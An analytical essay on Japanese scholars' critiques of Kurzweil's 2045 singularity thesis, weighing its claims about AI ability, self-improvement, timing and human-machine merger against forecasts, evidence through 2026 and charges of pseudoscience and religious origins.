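# Japanese Scholarly Critiques of the Technological Singularity

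## The 2045 claim and the Japanese researchers who rejected it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can follow. The best-known version comes from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045. Japanese writers call it the "2045 problem". Japan's computing societies discussed this 2045 thesis in 2014 and 2015. Several prominent researchers rejected it for different reasons, including the informatics scholar Toru Nishigaki, the mathematician Noriko Arai and the AI researchers Yutaka Matsuo and Hideyuki Nakashima. Nishigaki denied that a machine could have the autonomy of a living thing, while Matsuo was willing to suppose that machines might surpass the brain but disputed what was supposed to follow.

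### Four claims in one

Kurzweil's thesis bundles together four claims:

1. Ability: machines reach the level of human intelligence.
2. Self-improvement: those machines take over the work of improving technology, themselves included, and progress runs away.
3. Date: this happens around 2045, with human-level AI by about 2029.
4. Merger: people join their brains to machines, or move their minds into computers altogether.

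These claims can fail separately. A machine might match a good engineer and still leave engineering at roughly its old pace, because that pace also depends on experiments, factories and budgets. The date could be wrong by fifty years even if the other claims are right. Brain implants could spread without any machine reaching human ability. Only the date depends on the other claims, because it can't be right if the event never happens.

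Masahiko Tsukamoto, a Kobe University engineer who works on wearable computers, thought that ability and self-improvement are much more closely linked. In *編集にあたって* ("From the Editor"), Tsukamoto (2015) wrote that most people have at some time imagined computers overtaking us, but they tend to miss the next step, in which the new intelligence does science and scientific progress, gradual through human history, accelerates sharply. Tsukamoto held that if computers can overtake us, this further step is inevitable. The preface offers no argument for the inevitability, and Matsuo denied it within months.

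Tsukamoto quotes a passage about the date from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil wrote that by the middle of the 2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the intelligence created in a single year, at a total cost of about $10¹², will be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. A trillion dollars buys a billion $1,000 computers, which together perform 10³⁵ calculations per second. If that is a billion times all human intelligence today, then human intelligence amounts to 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as a single $1,000 computer. The quoted passage does not mention machines designing better machines. Kurzweil gets the 2045 date by extending the trend in computing power until hardware reaches a certain quantity.

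Japanese accounts discussed the merger, the strangest of the four claims, at length. Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist who became one of the main people explaining the thesis in Japan, described it in *技術的特異点* ("The Technological Singularity"), a short piece for a science museum. According to Matsuda (2012), Kurzweil expects molecule-sized robots to travel through the blood vessels and connect the brain to outside computers. Human intelligence amplified in this way would be more than a trillion times that of all humanity today, a thousand times the figure in Tsukamoto's quotation. Humanity's successors would then rule the universe.

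Hideyuki Tokuda, a computer scientist at Keio University, had raised some of this with Kurzweil in person, in an interview for the broadcaster NHK. Tokuda (2015) recalls in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points at Issue in the Singularity") that Kurzweil saw no difficulty in losing one's body, and gave the example of his own hobby of dancing as a young woman through a telepresence system. Tokuda was less sure that a humanlike entity without a body could recognise itself as a person.

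Transhumanism is a movement that aims to overcome human biological limits through technology, including by merging with machines. The 2045 thesis is a forecast, and a person can accept either without the other. Kurzweil holds both. The Japanese edition of *The Singularity Is Near* emphasized transhumanism in its title, which means "The Birth of the Post-Human".

Writers add to the confusion by using "singularity" for different ideas, any of which a critic can refute without refuting the others. Matsuda (2014), in *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* ("Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence"), means the moment when AI's capacity passes that of all human beings combined. Tsukamoto means the bend in the curve of science. Hiroshi Maruyama (2025), in *超知能のある社会* ("A Society with Superintelligence"), lists Kurzweil's cosmic epochs, where the singularity is the epoch in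 which technology and the brain fuse.

### Strong AI

The ability claim is also ambiguous, because "human-level" could mean that a machine can do what people do or that it has a mind. Strong AI is the usual term for a machine with a mind in the full sense, while weak AI is software that only performs tasks. The terms come from the American philosopher John Searle, who doubted that a computer could be conscious.

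Matsuda's paper for the 2014 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence runs the two meanings together. In Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), strong AI is AI with consciousness, and it is also another name for general AI, meaning AI that can turn to any task. The way to detect consciousness is the Turing test: a person converses with something behind a wall, and if the person cannot tell it from a human being, it counts as conscious. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass that test in 2029, so on Matsuda's reading a conscious machine arrives in 2029. (Matsuda adds that nobody need take the year very strictly.)

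Passing a conversational test is evidence of ability, but it is evidence of a mind only if one already accepts that such ability guarantees a mind. Searle did not accept this, and neither did most of the Japanese critics. The social scientist Shumpei Kumon also equated the two, but as a sceptic. In *近代の成熟と新文明の出現* ("The Maturity of the Modern Age and the Emergence of a New Civilisation"), Kumon (2017) defines a general AI as one that understands the meaning of language, has consciousness and pursues goals it has set for itself. Under that definition, a machine could outperform people at every task anyone set it and still not count as a general AI.

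### How the thesis reached Japan's computing societies

Matsuda's two-page 2014 paper begins with resource depletion. Matsuda argues that fossil fuels and buried resources made humanity rich, but will run out within decades as China and India develop. A sustainable society is unattainable, in Matsuda's view, because neither the universe nor human society ever stays in a steady state. Matsuda therefore concludes that by the end of the century industrial civilisation will either collapse into a second stone age or turn into something more than human, with the singularity as the border between our species and its successor. Matsuda's only support for Kurzweil's dates is Kurzweil's own law of accelerating progress, which generalises the growth of computing power. The rest of the paper describes what life would be like if the dates were right.

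Until 2029, Matsuda expects people to pair up with weak AI through glasses or contact lenses, much as human-computer teams were beating either humans or computers alone at chess when the paper was written. Matsuda expects strong AI to follow, and engineers might raise it like a child, in a real or virtual body. The paper then argues, as Kurzweil does not, that facts are the same whoever teaches them but values come from upbringing. On this view, a machine that Westerners raised would have Christian values, and one that the Chinese raised would put China at the centre of the world. Either would put Japan at a disadvantage, so Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit", which would make the country's AI researchers important.

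Matsuda saw dangers as well as promise in AI. He forecasts a wave of unemployment among office workers that moves too quickly for them to retrain, with the gains going to a few owners. For the time after 2045, he presents Kurzweil's hope of immortality through mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind into a computer, alongside two darker forecasts. In one, machines rule or exterminate us. The other is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction of a "godlike" machine that would wipe out humanity and perhaps create a new universe. Matsuda closes with a thought taken from de Garis, that God did not make man but man will make God. Nishigaki's charge that the singularity is at bottom a monotheistic idea therefore had some basis.

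The idea of the singularity reached a wider audience in January 2015, when the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a New Year feature titled "The Future of Humanity and ICT: 30 Years to the Singularity?". In the preface, Tsukamoto wrote that the idea was fairly familiar in Europe and America and attracted public and corporate money there, while few people in Japan knew of it and the government's long-term science strategy left it out. Tsukamoto argued that the society should take up the subject because the singularity might happen within most readers' lifetimes and information technology would bring it about. The first half of the feature consisted of explanatory articles, and the second half of short opinions from people in many fields, including philosophers and science-fiction writers.

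Matsuda wrote the opening survey. In *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* ("The Business Impact of the Singularity"), Masayuki Hiroguchi (2015) of the office-equipment company Ricoh Japan treated the singularity as something to plan for. Hiroguchi wrote that a firm had about thirty years in which it could develop the core technology or the technologies around it, and that there was little point in thinking about what came afterwards, when companies and even states might no longer exist.

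Others in the same issue were unpersuaded. Tokuda accepted that technology had so far advanced exponentially but doubted that institutions would keep pace. He pointed out that under Japanese traffic law, a robot could go on a public road only if its makers turned it into a "vehicle" by fitting brake lights and indicators. If the law was that slow to accommodate a walking robot, it would take much longer to accommodate a digital copy of a person. This is an objection to the predicted date and to the merger of humans and machines, but not to the claim that machines could become intelligent, which does not depend on legal change.

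Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University, who works on the theory of living systems, directly criticised the claim that humans and machines will merge. Gunji (2015) argues in *シンギュラリティ* that saying a computer will replace a person assumes a single scale on which both can be measured. Calculation has such a scale, but the taste of grilled saury does not, because two people who eat the fish have two experiences, neither of them better. Nobody would stop eating saury because a computer had learned to taste it. Gunji also argues that when stimuli arrive one after another, a brain has to revise the assumptions with which it interprets them, and there is no unique way of doing so. An engineer can build one version of this process, but it will only ever be a metaphor for a person's judgement, not the judgement itself. Gunji therefore concludes that uploading is an illusion. Gunji accepted that machine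 intelligences would enter society and interfere with it, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not refute the other three claims.

In 2013, Matsuda published a book on the 2045 problem for general readers. The timeline in *シンギュラリティの最新動向* ("Latest Trends in the Singularity"; Hiroguchi, 2015) lists an NHK television special and a study group at the communications ministry in early 2015.

By 2016 the 2045 problem had reached a law-school journal, where Hatano (2016), in *SINGULARITYと法* ("Singularity and Law"), sorted the people who told the public not to worry into two camps. Some said that nobody understands the brain well enough to build a machine with autonomy and a will, or at least that such a machine is too far off to be worth discussing. Others said that engineers could build safety in, as they do with cars. Hatano thought the car comparison weak, because safety engineering deals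 with foreseeable hazards, and a friendly disposition installed by people might not last once the machine was changing itself. His objection is fair, and it also shows that the safety camp disputed only whether to fear what the 2045 thesis predicted.

Kumon rejected the 2045 date but was more alarmed by the singularity than most people who believed in it. He doubted that weak AI would grow into strong AI by itself, and could not believe that anyone would build strong AI within twenty or thirty years. But he thought that if somebody did, runaway self-improvement would probably follow, with a serious risk of human extinction, so he called for a worldwide ban on developing strong AI.

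### The critics

Nishigaki is an informatics scholar known for his theory of fundamental informatics, which grounds information in what matters to a living thing. His main work on the subject is *AI Genron* (2018), or "Principles of AI", subtitled "The Rule of God and the Freedom of Man". According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review, the book asks what AI is and what it can and cannot do, from both technological and philosophical perspectives. Nishigaki rejects the strong form of the ability claim because he argues that machines lack the autonomy of living things, and he sees the thesis as a whole as inherited from Jewish and Christian monotheism.

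Arai also disputes the claim about AI's ability, but on different grounds. She trained in law and then in mathematical logic, and at the National Institute of Informatics she led a project to build software that could pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam. Her best-known book is *AI vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks* (2018), but she had already stated its central objection in an interview for *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a collection from the Tokyo policy institute NIRA. She saw deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on data, as something like principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for reducing data to its main lines of variation. She thought it would never arrive at an understanding of meaning, and she could not believe that AI would come to exceed human beings in rational judgement. She said this years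 before the arrival of language models as people now know them, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie ChatGPT and later systems. Because her objection makes a prediction about what such methods can do as well as a point about minds, later events could disprove it more easily than Nishigaki's.

Nakashima and Matsuo are both AI researchers, a generation apart. Nakashima, born in 1952, belongs to the older tradition of writing knowledge down as logic. According to Chukyo University's profile for a lecture he gave in 2017, he studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and wrote a doctoral thesis on the logic-programming language Prolog that influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. He later spent many years at the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, and by 2017 he was honorary president of Future University Hakodate.

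Matsuo worked on deep learning at the University of Tokyo and wanted Japan to win at it. He also chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. NIRA's *人工知能の近未来* (2015), the Japanese original of the interviews, lists a book he published that year, with a title about whether AI will surpass human beings and a subtitle about what lies beyond deep learning. He questioned whether AI could improve itself. He told NIRA that even if AI came to exceed the human brain, he found it hard to imagine one AI creating another, because AI is by nature a subsystem of human society, in which people set a goal and the machine finds a good way to reach it. That premise may well be true, but his conclusion does not follow from it, because people can give an AI the goal of building a better AI.

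## Is the singularity pseudoscience?

Pseudoscience is work that its supporters present as science without holding it to scientific standards. Philosophers disagree about where the boundary lies, but critics of the singularity mostly rely on a few tests. One, from the philosopher Karl Popper, is whether a theory makes risky predictions, meaning ones that could easily turn out false. Another is whether supporters can explain away every failed prediction, which would make their theory immune to evidence. Critics also look for scientific trappings, such as technical terms, graphs and "laws", that give a claim unearned authority.

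The 2045 thesis contains a forecast and a good deal of speculation, so anyone who calls it pseudoscience has to show more than that Kurzweil is wrong, or that nobody can know. A forecast of snow in Kobe on 3 March can be tested, so it is not pseudoscience even if no snow falls. Speculation is not pseudoscience either, as long as the speaker calls it speculation. A physicist who wonders whether other universes exist may have no way of finding out, but has misled nobody.

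### Who used the word

Japanese writers can call something pseudoscience with the fairly neutral *giji kagaku* (疑似科学) or the ruder *ese kagaku* (似非科学). Yamamoto's review of Nishigaki's *AI Genron* uses neither term. Yamamoto instead reports the phrases "mythical illusion", for people's beliefs about AI, and "new mystical story", for the singularity hypothesis as a comfort to the many people whom economic progress leaves behind.

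Nishigaki also accuses Kurzweil of a contradiction. On his reading, Kurzweil hopes to build a machine with absolute knowledge by reverse-engineering the human brain, but the brain is imperfect, so a copy would have human limits. I don't think this makes the plan incoherent, because engineers could speed up or edit a copied brain. Kurzweil's claim about ability also doesn't require absolute knowledge, only more than people have.

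Kaori Ishida identified five "aporias", or unresolved difficulties, in singularity theory. They include symbol grounding (connecting words to the things, perceptions and actions they are about) and the frame problem (getting a machine to work out which facts matter to the task at hand). Ishida had nonetheless used the theory to think about "Homo Machinalius", a being that would combine robots, AI and *Homo sapiens*, and maintained that such study was not useless. *Viewing Singularity from Various Perspectives* (2018), a paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the debate as ambiguous and often no more than "position talk", a Japanese expression for arguing whatever suits one's own interests.

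The explicit charge of pseudoscience comes from French-speaking critics. Ben-Ari (2017), in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, objected that people who extrapolate human life expectancy ignore wars, famines and global warming. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* ("The Promises of the Technological Singularity"), made the fullest case, using Popper's test along with ideas from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the sociologist Robert Merton.

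Both draw on the French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whose book *Le mythe de la Singularité* (*The Myth of the Singularity*, 2017) appeared in Japanese the same year. It compares the singularity with Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that regarded the material world as a flawed creation from which special knowledge could free the spirit. The likeness is clearest in mind uploading, which treats the body as something to escape. The publisher's description calls the singularity a "new millenarianism", after the belief in a coming age of salvation. Nishigaki similarly charges that the idea has a Jewish and Christian origin. A resemblance to religion may explain why people find an idea attractive, but it isn't evidence about whether computers will outperform engineers.

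### From Moore's law to intelligence

Kurzweil's argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that this pattern has roughly held for more than half a century. But it is not a law of nature. Manufacturers sustained it with enormous investment, and they can't keep shrinking components forever.

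Interested parties even dispute whether Moore's law still holds. Leroux and Larivée recount that the head of Nvidia, which makes graphics processors, declared the law over while presenting new chips. A few days later, the head of Intel declared it alive, also while presenting new chips. Nvidia gained if customers believed that parallel processing had replaced miniaturisation, while Intel gained if they believed that miniaturisation still had a future.

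Kurzweil answers the objection about the physical limit with the "law of accelerating returns". As *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains, he grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. But he holds that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially because new technologies take over from old ones. He traces this pattern from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and human tools to the singularity, which he calls our "destiny". Matsuda explained the law to Japanese readers as an extension of Moore's law to many technologies, but translated its name with the economists' term for increasing returns, a different idea.

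The charge of immunity has force here. Kurzweil can count continued improvement in chips in the law's favour, and if the improvement stops, he can say that a successor is on its way. Without a deadline for the successor, no slowdown in any one technology counts against the law. The long historical charts have a further weakness in how their data were selected. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, warns about this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and credits the point to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. People remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of "major milestones" will tend to cluster near the present, no matter when someone draws it up.

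But Kurzweil also attached numbers to the law, so the hardware forecast behind his date is a testable prediction, and so far it is going badly. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A newsletter essay, *Halfway to the Singularity*, checks progress towards that figure. Computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that, so the doubling time fell from about 16 months to 12. If that acceleration had continued, the machines built in a single year of the mid-2040s would have reached Kurzweil's total of 10³⁵ calculations per second, but it did not. By 2023, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and on Kurzweil's own data it bought about a hundredth of that. To get from there to 10²⁶ by 2045, price-performance would have to double every six or seven months for 22 years.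 The essay gives 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as a much more likely figure for 2045.

It is harder to assess whether more computing power would produce intelligence. Leroux and Larivée argue that a more powerful computer processes data more efficiently but no more intelligently, because greater complexity does not create new properties. Following Ganascia, they add that machines generate no knowledge of their own. A program that finds a cancer on an X-ray relies on medical knowledge that people gave it.

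They are right that computing power alone is not enough, because a bad program gives bad answers however fast the chip is. Gunji's objection about scales also applies to Kurzweil's ratios. Dividing one number of calculations per second by another compares calculation speeds, and it takes a further argument to call the result a comparison of intelligence.

The stronger claim, that more computing brings no new abilities, has proved wrong. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled every six months over the preceding decade. That is about a million-fold increase in ten years, compared with 32-fold if it had doubled every two years. Better methods contributed too, but the larger models could do things that smaller ones could not. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems whose answers nobody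 could have transferred to it. Most of the million-fold increase came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter a great deal, but his curve for the price of computing left out the growth in spending, which mattered more than the fall in price.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/*x* does at zero. An exponential curve has no such point. It is finite at every date, and a doubling every two years looks the same in 1990 as in 2040. Leroux and Larivée find it paradoxical that believers rely on the smooth continuation of Moore's law and then predict a sudden break in history. I don't think this is a contradiction, because a smooth rise in computing power could cross a threshold, just as steadily heated water eventually boils. But the break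 would then depend on what machines do after they cross it, and a chart of computing power is no evidence about that.

### A Japanese argument that Kurzweil predicted too little

In *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI Systems Are Evolving Faster than Exponentially"), Nakashima and the mathematician Ichiro Tsuda (2025) agree that Kurzweil neglects the programs that run on the chips, but they conclude that this makes his forecast too low.

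Their argument begins with a chip of fixed size onto which engineers fit *N* times as many components. The components lie on a surface, so the distance between neighbours shrinks by a factor of √*N*. If each component only has to communicate with its neighbours, the shorter distance makes the computation √*N* times faster. The chip also has room for a program *N* times as large. Multiplying the two gains gives *N*^1.5. For *N* = 4, the chip runs twice as fast and has four times the capacity, a combined gain of a factor of 8.

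If signals have to cross the whole chip, the distance is the same as before and so is the speed. This is the case that Nakashima and Tsuda say fits Kurzweil's prediction. They argue that modern AI belongs to the local case, because graphics processors running transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. (In practice heat has held back chip speeds since the mid-2000s, so √*N* is better read as what geometry allows than as what manufacturers achieved.)

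Nakashima and Tsuda then conclude that overall improvement is the "exponential of the exponential", but this does not follow from the geometry. Suppose *N* doubles every two years, so that after *t* years *N* = 2^(*t*/2). Then *N*^1.5 = 2^(3*t*/4), which doubles every 16 months, and progress that would have taken forty years takes about 27. This growth is faster but still an ordinary exponential, a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the same holds for any fixed power greater than 1.

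An exponential of an exponential would be something like 2^*N*, where *N* itself grows exponentially. As *N* doubles from 1 to 16, 2^*N* goes through 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each number the square of the one before. For such growth, Nakashima and Tsuda need a premise under which progress rises exponentially with the size of the program. They say that a program *N* times as large can handle more than *N* times as much information, but this would also be true if the amount grew as *N*^1.5 or *N*², and neither would be enough.

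Counting the possible states of an *N*-bit memory would give 2^*N*, but that would be a poor measure of progress. Adding a single bit doubles the count without making the computer twice as good.

Feedback is a more plausible premise. In Hutter's version, computing speed doubles every two years *of work*. Once AI systems do that work, each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it is faster even than an exponential of an exponential, which stays finite at every date. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal infinity. A weaker feedback, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, would produce Nakashima and Tsuda's result. Either way, the conclusion depends on machines improving machines,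 and the spacing of components is no evidence for or against that.

They are also a little unfair to Kurzweil, who, as Hutter remarks, had already produced double-exponential and singular plots. And if the check on his price-performance data is right, his hardware forecast was too high.

Their claim can at least be tested. Growth that feeds on itself bends upwards on a logarithmic chart, where ordinary exponential growth is a straight line, and *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) identifies this bend as the sign to look for. The bend could appear before machines match people in general, because an AI might become good at developing AI or computers while remaining worse than people at most other things.

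### How the forecasts turned out

Leroux and Larivée cite the variety of predicted dates as a sign that the singularity is not a scientific hypothesis. The writer Vernor Vinge, for example, forecast it for 2023 and Kurzweil for 2045. Leroux and Larivée ask how the predictions can be so precise when believers agree on neither the year nor the form it will take. But disagreement between forecasters does not make any single forecast untestable. Vinge's date has passed without a singularity, so by Popper's standard his forecast was a testable prediction that failed. Popper's objection would apply to a believer who treated every date as confirmed whatever happened.

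More recent forecasts allow a better test because they concern specific abilities over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had been more bullish than most.

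| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

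In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but it happened in 2026. Todd attributes the errors partly to not having appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Kurzweil has long made a similar complaint, that people extrapolate in straight lines.

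Bold forecasts have failed too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks some of the best-known public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and counted four as wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks bold, widely publicized predictions, so a high failure rate is not surprising. Its results are also compatible with Todd's finding that what AI company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Grading by the stated year will mark many such predictions wrong, even though they were closer than almost anyone else's.

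This weakens another of Leroux and Larivée's arguments. They apply Merton's norm that scientists should seek knowledge rather than personal gain, and, following Ganascia, they suspect technology companies of promoting the singularity for publicity and political advantage. That suspicion is a good reason to check what company leaders say. But by Todd's scoring, the people with the most to gain were only slightly too optimistic, and disinterested observers made larger mistakes.

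The ability claim is therefore testable, provided that "human-level" refers to what machines can do, not whether they have minds. So far, people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate. That doesn't validate Kurzweil's derivation of 2045, since a forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave. The rest of the thesis also hasn't followed automatically from higher scores. Todd notes that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters had expected.

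### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Tsukamoto called explosive scientific progress a necessary consequence of machines overtaking people. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disagreed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), predicting superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. Neither had much to measure at the time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that self-improvement might lead to an explosion or merely multiply the speed of progress, or the gains might quickly fizzle out. Researchers can look for the differences between these outcomes in a laboratory.

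Researchers at Arai's own institute have studied the singularity as they would a scientific hypothesis. In *現代AIはシンギュラリティに到達するのか？* ("Will Present-Day AI Reach the Singularity?"), Ryūnosuke Ishizaki and Mahito Sugiyama set out to examine whether language models can increase their own intelligence autonomously and exponentially. They combine the philosopher David Chalmers's conditions for a singularity with experiments on models that reward their own outputs, debug their own code or improve the programs that improve them.

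Evidence from the leading laboratories in late 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. According to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and where the new model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment.

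In late November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave an interview to Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* (2026), which *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic under a headline about DeepMind's models developing themselves. "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This seems to conflict with the October report. The situation may have changed in the few weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting any AI contribution to the next model, which the report also acknowledged. I give the report more weight because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while an executive in an interview has a product to promote.

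AI also can't yet do all the work of a research organisation. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could "not yet" automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

So the self-improvement claim is testable, and as of December 2026 it is undecided. AI clearly contributes to AI research, and Todd thinks progress moved onto a faster trend after 2024. But a change from one straight line to a steeper one fits a one-off gain, from better methods or more money, just as well as the beginning of a runaway. A trend that keeps getting steeper as AI does more of the work would distinguish a runaway from a one-off gain.

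The merger claim is the weakest. Part of it is a testable engineering prediction, that Kurzweil's blood-borne robots will connect brains to computers. Mind uploading is harder to test. Leroux and Larivée object that it presupposes dualism, the separation of mind from body, although a believer could reply that the mind is a pattern of activity which a computer might reproduce without transferring a soul. A more serious problem is that nobody has said how to tell whether an upload has worked. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father, using 50 boxes of letters, music and bills, DNA from around the grave, and memories that tiny robots would collect from living people's brains. If the result talked exactly as his father did, Kurzweil could call it a success and a sceptic could call it a good imitation, and no further conversation would settle which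 of them was right. The charge of pseudoscience is fair when Kurzweil presents this as one more result of exponential progress.

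## The singularity as a Jewish and Christian idea of salvation

Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father through technology expresses an ancient religious hope, and several scholars think much more of the 2045 thesis came from religion. Nishigaki made the fullest Japanese case for this in the fifth chapter of *AI Genron*, "AI and Monotheism", where he asks why Europe and America accepted transhumanism so readily. According to Yamamoto's review, he answers that the Western faith in progress, which he sees behind both AI and transhumanism, has its deepest source in monotheism. By monotheism he means Christian thought with ancient Judaism at its core.

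Nishigaki argues that the transhumanist ambition to build a machine with absolute knowledge rests on three ideas: a creator God with a plan of salvation, a world that follows *logos* (Greek for word or reason), and a chosen people who alone can interpret it. In this account, the ideas reached modern America through Paul, the Council of Nicaea, the Enlightenment and Calvinism. Nishigaki concludes that whoever controls AI could now rule through it by getting the public to take its output for the voice of a god.

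### Absolute knowledge and the three ideas

Nishigaki begins the book by asking whether AI is meant to provide knowledge that helps a living thing survive or absolute and universal truth. He thinks the researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who combined logical symbols at high speed, sought absolute truth, and that Kurzweil still does.

A person can expect an intelligence explosion without wanting one. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The last step is open to doubt, since better designers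 may face harder design problems, but this is an engineering objection. None of Good's premises involves God, a purpose in history or perfect knowledge.

Good's essay has some of the tone that Nishigaki dislikes, opening with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But someone who thinks the machine would kill everyone could equally accept Good's argument that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

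People who believe that one God made humanity already accept that there is a mind above the human one and that a maker can produce minds, so trying to make a mind themselves may seem a natural next step. But monotheists have also drawn the opposite conclusion. The first objection to thinking machines that Turing lists in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is the theological one, that God gives immortal souls to human beings and not to machines, so no machine can think. Turing replied that people who built such machines would be usurping God's power to create souls no more than parents do.

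Tomoyuki Hiroyasu, an engineer at Doshisha University, a Kyoto university with Christian roots, finds support in the Book of Genesis both for building a general AI and for leaving it alone. In his 2021 lecture *クララは電気羊の夢を見るか？* ("Does Klara Dream of Electric Sheep?"), he notes that God made human beings in his own likeness and left them free to betray him, so perhaps the builders of a general AI ought to give it free will too, even if it turns on them. But God also expels Adam and Eve from Eden for wanting to be like their creator, and grows angry with the builders of the Tower of Babel. Hiroyasu takes these stories to mean that people have some powers they ought not to use, and that it is better for humans not to behave like the creator. If Genesis can be used to support both positions, belief in it doesn't explain why anyone would build such an AI.

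People outside the monotheistic religions have also imagined artificial people. In the *Liezi*, an old Chinese Daoist text, a craftsman shows a king a singing, dancing figure of leather and wood, and the king takes it for a man. *未来技術の倫理* ("The Ethics of Future Technologies"), a book from the Tokyo publisher Keiso Shobo, begins the history of AI with an age-old human desire for mechanical minds. According to the book, from the middle of the twentieth century people combined this desire with the new idea of information, which let them describe humans and machines in the same terms. This account explains the timing of AI better than Nishigaki's does, because monotheism is well over two thousand years older than the first AI laboratory, while information theory is only about ten years older.

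Nishigaki's argument about logos is stronger. Greek philosophers held that correct reasoning leads to truth. Once Christians had combined this with belief in a creator, they could think of the universe as having a design that reason can understand. At least one pioneer of computing, Charles Babbage, thought this way. Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, published a work of theology in 1837 in which he compared the laws of nature to the rules of a calculating engine. He suggested that a miracle might be a step that the designer had set in advance.

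But Nishigaki's account leaves out Islam. Muslim scholars also believed in one creator and studied Greek logic, and the word "algorithm" comes from the name of one of them, al-Khwarizmi. If that combination leads to transhumanism, it should have done so in the Islamic world too. Logos also fits the AI of the 1950s better than the AI of the 2020s. Engineers train a language model on an enormous amount of text and find out afterwards what it can do, rather than deducing it from axioms.

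Nishigaki uses "the chosen people" to mean those with the authority to interpret the logos, who in the past were the clergy. A modern candidate might be Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to set up in California with money from Google. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010) notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Kurzweil's books served as its textbooks and that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. However, many institutions reject most of their applicants, so selective admission alone does not show a belief in a chosen people.

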